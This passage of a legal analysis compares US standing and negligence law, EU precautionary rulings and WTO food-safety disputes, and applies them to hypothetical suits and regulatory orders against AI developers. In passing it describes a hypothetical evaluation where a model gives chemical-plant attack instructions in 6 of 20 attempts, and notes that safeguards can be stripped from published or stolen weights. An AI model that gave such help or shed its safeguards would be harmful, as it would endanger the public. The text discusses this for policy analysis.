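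In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It found that the neighbours had standing because they faced an immediate injury from the plants' normal operation, which would warm the local lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and because the plants would probably not be built without the liability cap. The Court did not rely on the chance of a meltdown to establish standing. The subtitle of *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), in the Environmental Law Reporter, described the Court as jumping "standing hurdles".

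The Justices then upheld the cap as a rational way to encourage private nuclear power. They thought an accident costing more than $560 million very unlikely, and Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if one happened. In return for the cap, defendants had to waive their legal defences after a substantial accident, and victims got a guaranteed fund, which was more dependable than a claim against a utility that the accident might have bankrupted.

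If an accident had caused $56 billion of damage, the fund would have covered 1 percent of it, and compensation for the rest would have depended on a future Congress. The Court thus let Congress place most of the financial risk of the worst accidents on the people who might be harmed.

### A suit to stop an AI training run

Suppose an association asks a federal court to stop a company from training a new AI model. The association's expert testifies that the model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, who could be anywhere in the world.

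The environmental statute used against the collider would be little help, because the company is paying for the run itself. The association might instead claim public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety, which judges can sometimes prevent by injunction. It would still have to establish standing. Each member's risk is one in eight million, 40 times smaller than the lower figure in the methyl bromide case, one in 200,000. The expected number of deaths among the association's half a million members is 0.06. Each member's risk would reach one in 200,000 only if the disaster had a 4 percent chance of happening. The company would also cite *Clapper* if the disaster depended on what some unknown criminal might do with the model.

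The association would have better evidence than Wagner had, because AI developers' own safety frameworks list capabilities the developers consider dangerous. But the frameworks do not show how likely a particular run is to cause a disaster, and the people best placed to estimate that probably work for the company.

If delay cost $1 billion, a judge who simply weighed expected losses would stop the run if the chance of the disaster were above one in 13,000. But federal judges ordinarily require irreparable harm to be likely, and a one-in-a-thousand chance is not likely in any normal sense. They would also ask why the order should cover training and not just release, so the association would need evidence that the model could do harm during the run or that the company could not keep it secure afterwards. The suit would probably fail on these facts. A state court might be more willing to find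 standing, because states set their own rules on it, but the association would still have to justify the injunction.

*Duke Power* suggests that opponents of a training run could recruit the data centre's neighbours as plaintiffs, since they may already be breathing fumes from its generators. The neighbours would have a concrete injury, but a judge could remedy it by ordering cleaner generators and let the training continue.

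In Germany, a claimant could argue that scientists seriously discuss the danger, which the woman in Zurich failed to show about black holes. The claimant would still have to show that the state had taken no protective measures or only plainly inadequate ones. If the claim succeeded, the government would normally choose the precautions, and it might require testing or tighter security without stopping the run.

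## Precaution under scientific uncertainty: European and WTO rulings

The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious risk before the science is settled. It did not help the collider's opponents in Hawaii, but it is binding law in the European Union. The EU treaties make it a basis of environmental policy, and EU judges also apply it to public health, farming and the single market. WTO law gives governments less room to rely on it. A government that blocks food imports on health grounds must normally base the decision on a scientific risk assessment, and both the EU and Japan have lost cases because they did not.

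### Antibiotics in animal feed

For many years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make livestock gain weight faster. Doctors used some of the same drugs on people, and scientists feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass the resistance on. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws, banned four of these additives, including virginiamycin and bacitracin zinc. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, each asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban.

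The evidence on virginiamycin was mixed. According to Segnana (2002), *The Precautionary Principle*, Denmark had already banned it after a government laboratory warned about resistance. But Danish doctors did not yet use that family of antibiotics, and the laboratory saw no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but said nobody could fully assess the risk without figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of such transfer. The committee replied that the study added nothing new, but the Council still imposed the EU ban.

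In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), which remains the starting point for EU law on precaution, the court upheld a ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin as an additive in animal feed. The judges held that an authority may act before anyone has proved that a risk is real or serious, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Nor may it demand zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm. Before acting, it must obtain from independent experts as thorough a scientific risk assessment as the circumstances allow.

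The authority then decides how much risk society should accept. In the companion ruling, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance described this as setting a "critical probability threshold" above which preventive action is necessary. Neither the court nor the Council gave a figure, so nobody could check whether the antibiotics exceeded the threshold.

The judges looked only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion, but they reviewed the reasoning more strictly. According to Segnana, an institution that rejects its scientific committee's opinion must explain why, at a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's. The Council met this test because it had relied on much of the committee's analysis and disagreed mainly about what to do. The committee's remark about the rats did not count as a scientific opinion because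 the committee gave no reasons for it.

Pfizer also argued that resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems, and that new drugs could treat these infections. The court replied that resistance is practically irreversible, and that the Council could choose to protect the most vulnerable patients and preserve as many antibiotics as possible. Alpharma had a stronger procedural complaint, because nobody had asked the committee about bacitracin zinc. The judges still let the Council rely on what scientists knew about other antibiotics in the same class, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

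Segnana defends the rulings by arguing that scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should accept. The companies had alleged that the Council acted out of political expediency, and a court that defers on the science cannot easily tell whether that is true.

Later in 2002 the same court showed that precaution has limits. In *Artegodan*, it annulled decisions by the Commission, the EU's executive, to withdraw appetite suppressants from sale. The Commission had relied on exactly the same data as in 1996, when it let the drugs stay on the market, and the Court of First Instance noted that the Commission's assessment of the acceptable risk had not changed either. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the result in 2003 on a different ground, that the Commission had lacked the power to act.

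### Weedkiller and bees

In September 2016, 21 people went into shops in the French department of Ariège and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. At their criminal trial they pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle. The French judges asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide regulation was cautious enough. They worried above all that manufacturers supply the safety studies on their own products.

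The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the EU's pesticide regulation in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019), usually called *Blaise*. It reasoned that applicants must supply the studies because they bear the burden of proving that a pesticide is safe. This burden helps to ensure that pesticides are not presumed harmless. Regulators must also consider evidence that contradicts the applicant's studies, and must not automatically give those studies more weight. If the applicant fails to prove that the pesticide is safe, regulators must refuse approval, and they do not need a second assessment to justify the refusal.

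The judges also read the regulation as requiring regulators to examine how a product's ingredients act together and to rule out long-term toxicity, and said "cursory tests" are not enough for the latter. But they reviewed only the general rules, and only for manifest error. They expressly put aside criticism of how the Commission had approved glyphosate, so *Blaise* does not establish that glyphosate is safe.

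The case is harder when a regulator restricts a product it has already approved. In 2013 the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides because of the danger to bees. Scientists agreed that deaths of individual bees were linked to the risk to a colony, but they did not know how many deaths a colony could withstand. Bayer argued that the Commission should have waited for better test guidelines and new studies, and that the Commission needed stronger evidence against an approved product than against a new one.

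The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021). The Commission needed only solid and convincing evidence that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the approval criteria. It did not have to resolve that doubt. Once it had produced the evidence, the burden of proving safety returned to the manufacturer. The court added that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle is meant for cases where the science is uncertain.

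The Commission still lost part of the litigation. The General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not first assessed their impact (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018). The Commission's guidelines on precaution call for it to examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. The court thus enforced a duty to consider costs, but did not say how much a given reduction in risk was worth.

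### What the rulings of 2025 and 2026 changed

EU pesticide approvals expire, but the Commission can extend one if the new risk assessment is late through no fault of the manufacturer. In 2022 it extended glyphosate's approval by a year. In November 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission had wrongly refused to reconsider this extension and may not grant such extensions automatically or systematically, according to the Swiss news agency ATS (*La justice européenne donne raison aux ONG*, 2025). The lawyer for Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation among the claimants, says the Commission routinely extended more than 100 approvals in 2023 alone.

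The victory had little practical effect because the one-year extension had ended almost two years before the judgment, and the Commission had since approved glyphosate until 2033. According to Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026), the Commission replied in July 2026 that the new approval made any review of the old extension unnecessary. The foundation sued again in September for failure to act. If risk assessments are late and court judgments come even later, people are exposed for years to a risk that nobody has formally accepted.

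Challenges to the ten-year approval of glyphosate have fared worse. On 4 November 2026 the General Court dismissed a challenge by the group Antidote Europe, which had cited the World Health Organization cancer agency's finding that glyphosate is probably carcinogenic. The Commission had relied on two EU agencies that disagreed with that finding. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?* explains that environmental groups can ask the Commission to review its decision, but must themselves raise substantial doubts about it. If they then go to court, they cannot introduce new grounds or evidence. The article argues that these limits make the procedure ineffective. A separate case was still undecided on 30 October, according to Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026).

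A manufacturer seeking approval for a pesticide must prove that it is safe, but once the Commission grants approval, a citizens' group that challenges the decision must provide evidence against it. A court can therefore uphold the Commission's decision to ban a pesticide or to approve it, even when the scientific doubt is the same.

### One cancer in a million

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, lets each member state choose its own level of protection. Article 5.1 requires the state to base its measures on a risk assessment, but Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient. It must then seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

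In the leading case, *EC – Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged the European ban on beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The first panel seemed to require proof that the risk reached some minimum size. The WTO's Appellate Body found no such requirement in the agreement. The risk could be small, and the assessment did not have to quantify it, but the risk had to be more than the theoretical uncertainty that remains because science can never prove a substance absolutely safe. Governments could also consider risks outside the laboratory, such as farmers misusing the hormones, and could rely on the views of a respected minority of scientists.

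Dr George Lucier, an expert advising the panel, gave the only such figure. He estimated that about 110,000 in a million women would develop breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogen. That lifetime risk, one in a million, is a thousandth of OSHA's one in a thousand, and it matches EPA's goal for air pollution. The EU then had about 190 million women, so the estimate implies about 190 cancers.

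No survey of patients could confirm or refute a claim of one extra case of breast cancer among a million women, because if each woman has an 11 percent chance of the disease, the number of cases typically varies by about 313 through chance alone.

The Appellate Body gave Lucier's figure little weight because he had not based it on his own research into hormone residues in meat, not because it was small. The studies that did examine those residues had found them safe when farmers used the hormones properly. The EU also feared misuse but had not assessed how likely it was, and for one hormone it had no risk assessment at all. The EU lost because its evidence did not support a ban, but it kept the ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year.

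The EU had also invoked the precautionary principle. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle is a general rule of international law. It found that Article 5.7 reflects the principle, but held that the principle could not override the duty to assess risks.

### Apples, modified crops and a second look at hormones

*Japan – Apples* (2003) narrowed the Article 5.7 exception for insufficient evidence. To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards with a buffer zone of about 500 metres and three inspections a year. Scientists had studied the disease for some 200 years, and the panel found only a negligible risk that ripe, healthy apples would carry it. The Appellate Body held that uncertainty alone does not trigger the exception. The evidence must be too thin for an adequate risk assessment, so a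 government that has plenty of studies but distrusts their conclusions cannot use it.

The EU faced the same problem in *EC – Biotech* (2006), which concerned genetically modified crops. Six member states had banned crops that the EU had already approved. The panel rejected their argument that the evidence was insufficient, because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops and found no reason for a ban. It also ruled that the EU had caused undue delay by suspending approvals between 1999 and 2003. The panel expressly did not decide whether modified crops are safe.

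The hormone dispute returned after the EU commissioned new studies and replaced its ban. In *Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body criticised the panel for weighing the science itself. It said a panel should check that the risk assessment comes from a respected source, even one with a minority view, that "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support it, and that its results justify the measure. The Appellate Body also faulted the panel for consulting two experts who had helped prepare the international safety evaluations that the EU disputed. It could not complete the analysis itself, so it never decided whether the new ban was lawful. The parties settled the trade dispute with a quota for hormone-free beef.

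These rulings let governments respond to very small risks but require them to study the specific risk they cite. The EU could have banned hormones over a one-in-a-million cancer risk if credible research on hormone residues had pointed to it. Japan lost because its research did not show that apples spread fire blight, even though the disease is serious.

### One feed additive under three systems

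Suppose workers in feed mills breathe dust from an additive. Rats given high doses develop tumours, but nobody has studied the workers. The most likely estimate of the lifetime risk of fatal cancer is one in 20,000, and a cautious estimate is one in 2,000. A respected minority of toxicologists think the cautious figure is right.

| | US significant-risk rule | EU precautionary principle | WTO food safety agreement |
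|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden? | OSHA | The producer, once the authority has raised reasonable doubt | The complaining state, until it makes a case that the importing state must answer |
| How much evidence? | Enough to show that a significant risk is more likely than not | Solid evidence of a risk, without proof that it is real | A specific risk assessment based on respectable science |
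| How large a risk? | Significant, which in OSHA's practice includes one in a thousand | No fixed minimum | No fixed minimum |
| Who chooses the level of protection? | OSHA, within what the statute allows | The EU institutions | The importing state |

OSHA would have trouble regulating, because even the cautious estimate of the risk is half the usual threshold of one in a thousand. It would have to justify both using a lower threshold and relying on the cautious estimate.

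An EU ban would probably survive a legal challenge. The minority's work gives the Commission a reason to doubt the additive's safety, and the producer cannot remove that doubt by pointing out that most scientists disagree. The Commission would still have to address the majority's reasoning and consider the cost of a ban.

At the WTO, the minority's assessment could support the ban if it examined this additive and this kind of exposure. The exporting country's best argument might then be that sealed sacks or dust extraction would protect workers just as well. The agreement forbids a measure if a reasonably available alternative achieves the chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less.

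OSHA's case is the most sensitive to the numbers. It would become easy if the most likely estimate rose to one in 500, while the legal position in the EU and at the WTO would hardly change. If the rat study turned out to be worthless, all three measures would be hard to defend.

### If the Commission restricted an AI model

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new for there to be a body of case law on them, so any account of how judges would review them is an inference from other fields.

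Suppose Commission evaluators ask a model for help attacking a chemical plant's control system, and it gives working instructions in 6 of 20 attempts. In the developer's own test, with the model's safeguards switched on, it gives none in 20 attempts. The Commission orders the model off the European market, and the developer asks the General Court to annul the order. The developer could bring the case because the order is addressed to it and, although the order is called a "request", the threat of a fine suggests that it is legally binding.

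The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Pfizer and Alpharma failed to get such a suspension in 1999. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judge could not rule out a transfer of resistance and thought it would have very serious consequences. A judge might reason the same way about the risk of an attack on a chemical plant.

The judges would first have to decide how much evidence the Act requires. It lets the Commission demand safeguards when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely. The next clause, on restricting or withdrawing a model, does not include those words, so the Commission could argue that it only has to show that a withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". The developer would reply that the most drastic remedy cannot require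 less evidence than a milder one. The developer would have the better argument because of the principle of proportionality.

Six successes in 20 are evidence of a real capability, so the feared risk is not purely hypothetical. But they provide little evidence of how often an attacker would use the model or whether the attack would work. *Pfizer* suggests that the Commission would not need to calculate that probability, but it would have to explain how the capability could lead to harm. The developer's result would also be inconclusive, because a safeguard that failed 10 percent of the time would still get through 20 independent attempts without failing about 12 percent of the time.

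It is less certain that the burden of proof would then shift to the developer. Pesticide makers must prove safety because they need approval before they can sell. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they do not need a licence from the Commission. In *Bayer CropScience*, the court returned the burden to a manufacturer that had carried it from the start, and a court might refuse to extend that reasoning to a product that anyone may sell until the Commission objects. The pesticide regulation is also expressly based on the precautionary principle, while the AI Act has no such clause. Under *Blaise*, the principle is binding wherever EU lawmakers protect human health, which would cover a poisonous release from a chemical plant more clearly than harm to "society as a whole".

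The Commission would be most open to challenge on its reasoning. If the Act's scientific panel had advised against a withdrawal, the Commission would need equally scientific reasons for ordering one. The fipronil ruling suggests that it should also examine what users would lose, and whether tighter safeguards or access limited to vetted customers would be enough. The General Court can also be demanding about technical criteria. In June 2026, according to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria*, it annulled rules that denied a green-investment label to makers of business jets. The Commission had judged the manufacture of the jets by their in-flight emissions and ignored their ability to use sustainable fuel, though it had considered this for airliners. Although that case did not involve precaution, a developer could use it to attack an order that relied only on the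 amount of computing used in training, or that spared a rival model with the same test results.

If the Commission decided to do nothing, a person worried about the model would struggle to get that decision reviewed. The procedure that environmental groups used against glyphosate covers only environmental law, and ordinary actions require a claimant to be individually concerned, which a member of the public rarely is. Judges would therefore be much more likely to hear complaints that the Commission had been too strict than complaints that it had been too lenient.

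### Whether trade law would reach the restriction

The SPS Agreement would almost certainly not apply to restrictions on a language model. It covers risks from pests, diseases, and additives or contaminants in food, drink and feed. The *Biotech* panel read these categories broadly enough to include the spread of modified genes to other plants, but a language model fits none of them. The developer's home country therefore could not rely on Article 5.1 to demand a risk assessment.

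Other WTO agreements might apply. If the model were built into a product such as a robot, the agreement on technical barriers to trade could prohibit a general product rule that restricted trade more than necessary. But customers usually use models over the internet, so the agreement on services is more relevant. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body treated an American ban on online betting as a limit of zero on a service that the United States had promised to admit. A country whose developer had lost access to the European market could make a similar claim if the EU's commitments on computer services cover AI models. No WTO ruling has settled whether they do.

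The EU could defend the restriction by showing that it was necessary to protect life or public order. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), which concerned a similar exception for trade in goods, the Appellate Body held that France did not have to quantify the risk from asbestos and could aim to eliminate it. The complaining country would probably do better to propose a less restrictive safeguard, or to show that the EU had not restricted comparable European models.

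Even a successful complaint might have no effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it, so a government that loses before a panel can stall the ruling by appealing. The EU and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, has not joined them.

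## Reasonable care: how negligence law weighs risk against precaution

When no regulator has limited a dangerous activity, courts usually decide how much risk is acceptable under negligence law. The test is reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Choi notes that the standard is how people should behave, not how they usually do, and that a jury ordinarily applies it. Almost any activity can injure someone, so even a reasonable person doesn't take precautions against every danger. The leading cases address which dangers a reasonable person would leave unguarded.

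### Judge Hand's barge

The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 two men from a tug carelessly retied the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, at a Manhattan pier. The barge broke loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had left 21 hours earlier and later invented a story to explain his absence. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless.

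Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the severity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, now called the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

Hand put no figures into it. The barge's hire apparently already included a bargee from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., so keeping him aboard during those hours would have cost little, say $5 a day. Suppose a barge in that crowded harbour had a one in 1,000 chance each day of an accident that he could stop from sinking her, and that the loss would be $25,000:

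P × L = 1/1,000 × $25,000 = $25

Leaving the barge empty would then be negligent. On a quiet night the chance might be one in 10,000, so the expected loss would be $2.50, less than a watchman's wages. Hand accepted that the danger varied with place and time, and that the barge must not be "the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

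The formula measures aggregate risk, so it gives the same answer whether one person faces a one in 1,000 chance of death or a thousand people each face a one in a million chance.

### One precaution at a time

Hand compared the danger with one missing precaution, a man on board. He did not ask whether carrying flour by barge was worthwhile. Suppose a factory causes $100,000 of expected harm a year and could add these safeguards in order:

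| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | $10,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Second valve | $15,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Backup tank | $30,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

If the factory brings in $10 million a year, comparing that sum with the $100,000 of harm would excuse it from adding any safeguards, even an alarm that prevents harm worth six times its cost. Judging the safeguards as a package would lead to the opposite mistake. Together they cost $55,000 and prevent $85,000 of harm, so the factory would have to add the tank too, even though it costs six times as much as the harm it prevents.

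The Hand formula requires the alarm and the valve but not the backup tank. The law in effect tolerates the remaining $20,000 of expected harm a year, and the people who suffer it recover nothing in negligence, even if the tank would have saved them. A claimant therefore usually has to identify a precaution that was worth taking and that would have prevented the injury.

### A cricket ball, burning oil and a coal mine

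English judges weigh the same considerations differently. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), decided by the House of Lords, a batsman at a Manchester cricket ground hit a ball over the fence and injured Miss Stone, who was standing outside her house almost 100 yards away. The top of the fence was 17 feet above the pitch. Lord Porter thought the evidence proved six such hits in 38 years. If one in 50 of those balls struck somebody, there would be one injury about every 320 years.

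The club won. It knew that a ball might leave the ground, but Lord Porter held that it was liable only if injury was probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. Lord Reid said that judges should consider how likely and how serious an injury was, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. He added that a club should not play cricket on a ground at all if it could not do so without creating a substantial risk.

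The club unusually had no liability insurance, according to Lunney's *Six and out?* (2003). Lunney found no other reported case in which a cricket club had escaped liability in such circumstances. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the English High Court nevertheless reaffirmed the decision in November 2020.

Lord Reid returned to small risks in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council in London. Careless engineers on the *Wagon Mound* had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Two days later the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal from welding fell on something flammable floating in it, and the fire damaged two ships. The trial judge found that the engineers would have thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances.

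The shipowners won anyway. Lord Reid explained that *Bolton* did not let people ignore every small risk. A reasonable person would ignore a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because spilling the oil was an offence and wasted money.

The wharf's owners had already sued over the same fire and lost, because the court found that nobody could have foreseen that the oil would burn. They had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, since their own manager had allowed the welding to resume. If the engineers should have foreseen a fire, so should he, and in New South Wales at that time a claimant's own carelessness defeated the whole claim. A court's finding about a risk can therefore depend on which facts the parties have an interest in proving.

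*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English Court of Appeal decision, concerned a statutory duty. A miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act required the owner to keep such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could escape liability only by proving a "gross disproportion" between them. The Coal Board had not proved one, so the miner's widow won.

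Asquith gave no ratio. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that safety spending should be as much as three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two if the risk was low and ten if it was high.

To compare the tests, suppose an activity could kill one person, we value a life at $13 million, and a precaution would eliminate the risk. The expected loss is then $1,300 a year if the yearly chance of death is 1 in 10,000, and $130,000 if it is 1 in 100.

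| Yearly chance of a death | Yearly cost of precaution | Hand formula | Lord Reid in *Bolton* | *Wagon Mound No. 2* | *Edwards* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | $100 | Required | Not required | Required | Required |
| One in 10,000 | $2,500 | Not required | Not required | Probably not required | Required |
| One in 10,000 | $50,000 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
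| One in 100 | $250,000 | Not required | Required, or stop the activity | Not addressed | Required |

The table assumes that a judge would call a risk of one in 10,000 small and one in 100 substantial. *Bolton* is the most lenient test when the danger is small and the precaution cheap, but it is stricter than the Hand formula when the danger is substantial. Lord Reid may have overstated the law on that point. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), the House of Lords held that a factory with a slippery floor did not have to close, because the danger was not great enough to justify so drastic a step.

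### When a whole industry takes too little care

Defendants often argue that they did what everyone else in the business does. Hand dealt with this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Hand thought most tug owners did not supply radios, although the trial judge had found that almost all such tugs carried them.

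Hand held the tugs' owners liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires. A radio receiver cost little and could save a barge and its crew.

Custom still counts as evidence. A defendant who omits a precaution will struggle to call it impractical if nearly every competitor takes it. If nobody takes it, the claimant has to explain why the whole industry is wrong. Custom can also help a court that lacks figures. In the barge case, Hand left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night and suggested that custom might settle this.

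Doctors and lawyers get more protection, because courts usually judge them by the accepted practice of their profession. Choi suggests that this standard may suit AI developers better while methods are changing fast and experts disagree. A developer who followed one recognised school of practice would then have taken enough care, even if other experts strongly objected. But only a few companies build frontier models, so the likely defendants would largely set the standard themselves.

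### Whether reasonable care means cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972) that Hand had stated the economic logic behind negligence law, which is that society is better off letting an accident happen if preventing it would cost more than the accident itself. Posner examined 1,528 American appeal decisions from 1875 to 1905 and thought they largely fitted this account. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law that does not bind courts, takes an approach close to Hand's. It lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors, and its commentary accepts the label "cost-benefit test".

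Benjamin Zipursky objects in *Sleight of Hand* (2007) that courts do not ask jurors to balance costs and benefits. In *What Judges Tell Juries About Negligence* (2002), Kelley and Wendt reviewed the standard jury instructions of American states and found that almost none describe such a balance. California's instruction is to consider what a reasonably careful person would do in the same situation. Judges decided *Carroll Towing* itself, a shipping case, without a jury. For Zipursky, a reasonable person shows appropriate regard for other people's safety, which is different from minimising total costs.

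Gregory Keating argues in *Reasonableness and Rationality in Negligence Theory* (1996) that it is unfair to treat one person's savings as simply cancelling out another person's death. People need security from serious injury to live their lives at all, so losing it matters more than an equal financial loss spread over many customers or shareholders. On this view, a company may have to spend more to prevent deaths than the Hand formula requires, much as it must under *Edwards*.

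Stephen Gilles's *The Invisible Hand Formula* (1994) replied to the point about juries. An instruction about a reasonable person leaves jurors free to weigh risk against cost, and lawyers argue about both in front of them. Judges also weigh the two when they decide whether a claim is strong enough to go to a jury. The formula can therefore operate without appearing in the instructions, but this does not establish that jurors follow it. Researchers have used mock juries to test whether they do.

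Both sides agree that the law requires a cheap precaution against a grave danger. They disagree about cases like the $2,500 precaution in the table, where the cost is only moderately higher than the expected loss. In practice, the evidence is seldom good enough to identify such a case. Hand complained in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that statistics on probability were never available. As a judge, Posner wrote in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987) that the formula had "greater analytic than operational significance", because the parties do not usually give juries the figures. The plaintiff in that case, a hotel guest attacked by an intruder, lost partly because she had not shown what better security would have cost or achieved.

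### What AI developers owe, and to whom

The general duty of care covers how AI developers build, store and release a model, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Developers owe this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, including people who have never used the model.

Negligence law treats financial and emotional harm differently from physical harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human who did that would be liable, but the developer ordinarily owes no duty of care against purely financial loss, and the customer cannot sue the model because it is not a legal person. He proposes that courts recognise a duty not to release models whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

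Courts may also disagree about whether a developer is liable when criminals misuse its model. The modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is to hold a defendant responsible for enabling foreseeable misuse. AI companies' own warnings make it hard for them to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and state courts could split over AI in the same way.

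Choi expects courts to hold an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert to the same standard of care, because the standard is objective. He does not expect courts to require the use of research findings that practitioners have yet to adopt. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey's report for the research organisation RAND, excerpted in *AI Liability* (2024), lists likely precautions, including testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring use and protecting the model from theft. A developer that skips a common safety practice without an equally rigorous substitute is more likely to lose a negligence case. Companies' published safety frameworks could be evidence of which practices are common.

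### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its outputs. A developer can keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet, or publish them for anyone to copy. Ramakrishnan points out that people with modest technical skill can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and that the developer can no longer monitor or correct it. But publication also lets outside researchers do safety work that they couldn't do if the weights were private.

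The precaution here is withholding the weights. Its burden includes anything that researchers, other users and the developer would lose. The probability is how much releasing the weights would increase the chance of an attack, given that criminals could otherwise use a private model or one that somebody else had already published. The loss is the damage from that attack.

If withholding the weights costs $100 million and the feared attack would do $10 billion of damage, the precaution is worth taking when it lowers the chance of the attack by more than one percentage point. If the damage could be anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the break-even reduction ranges from 10 percentage points down to 0.01. A developer can roughly estimate its own costs, but the value of future research is much harder to estimate. Tests can show some of what the model can do, but users often find ways to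 improve a model after its release, and no test can measure how many people will try to misuse it.

A claimant would have a stronger case if they proposed a smaller precaution. If a three-month trial with vetted researchers cost $10 million, it would only have to lower the chance of the $10 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost.

### Securing the weights against theft

A thief who copies a model's private weights can remove its safeguards just as easily. The burden of preventing theft is the cost of better computer security and the staff time it takes up, which a company can estimate from its budget. The probability of harm depends on the chance of a theft and the chance that the thief then causes a disaster.

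Suppose extra security costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 4 percent, and one theft in 20 leads to a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm prevented is:

0.06 × 0.05 × $10 billion = $30 million

On these figures, the developer can leave out the extra security without being negligent. But theft also hurts the developer, which loses sales to whoever has the copy. If each theft costs it $500 million, the extra security saves it 0.06 × $500 million, or $30 million a year. Its net burden falls to $20 million, and leaving out the security becomes negligent. Lord Reid reasoned similarly about the oil spill when he counted the money the ship was losing as a reason to stop it.

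Security tests and records of past break-ins give some idea of how likely a theft is. Estimates of what thieves would do with the weights are mostly guesswork, and the result depends on them. If only one theft in 100 led to the disaster, the harm prevented would be $6 million and the extra security would again be optional.

### Using a model before release

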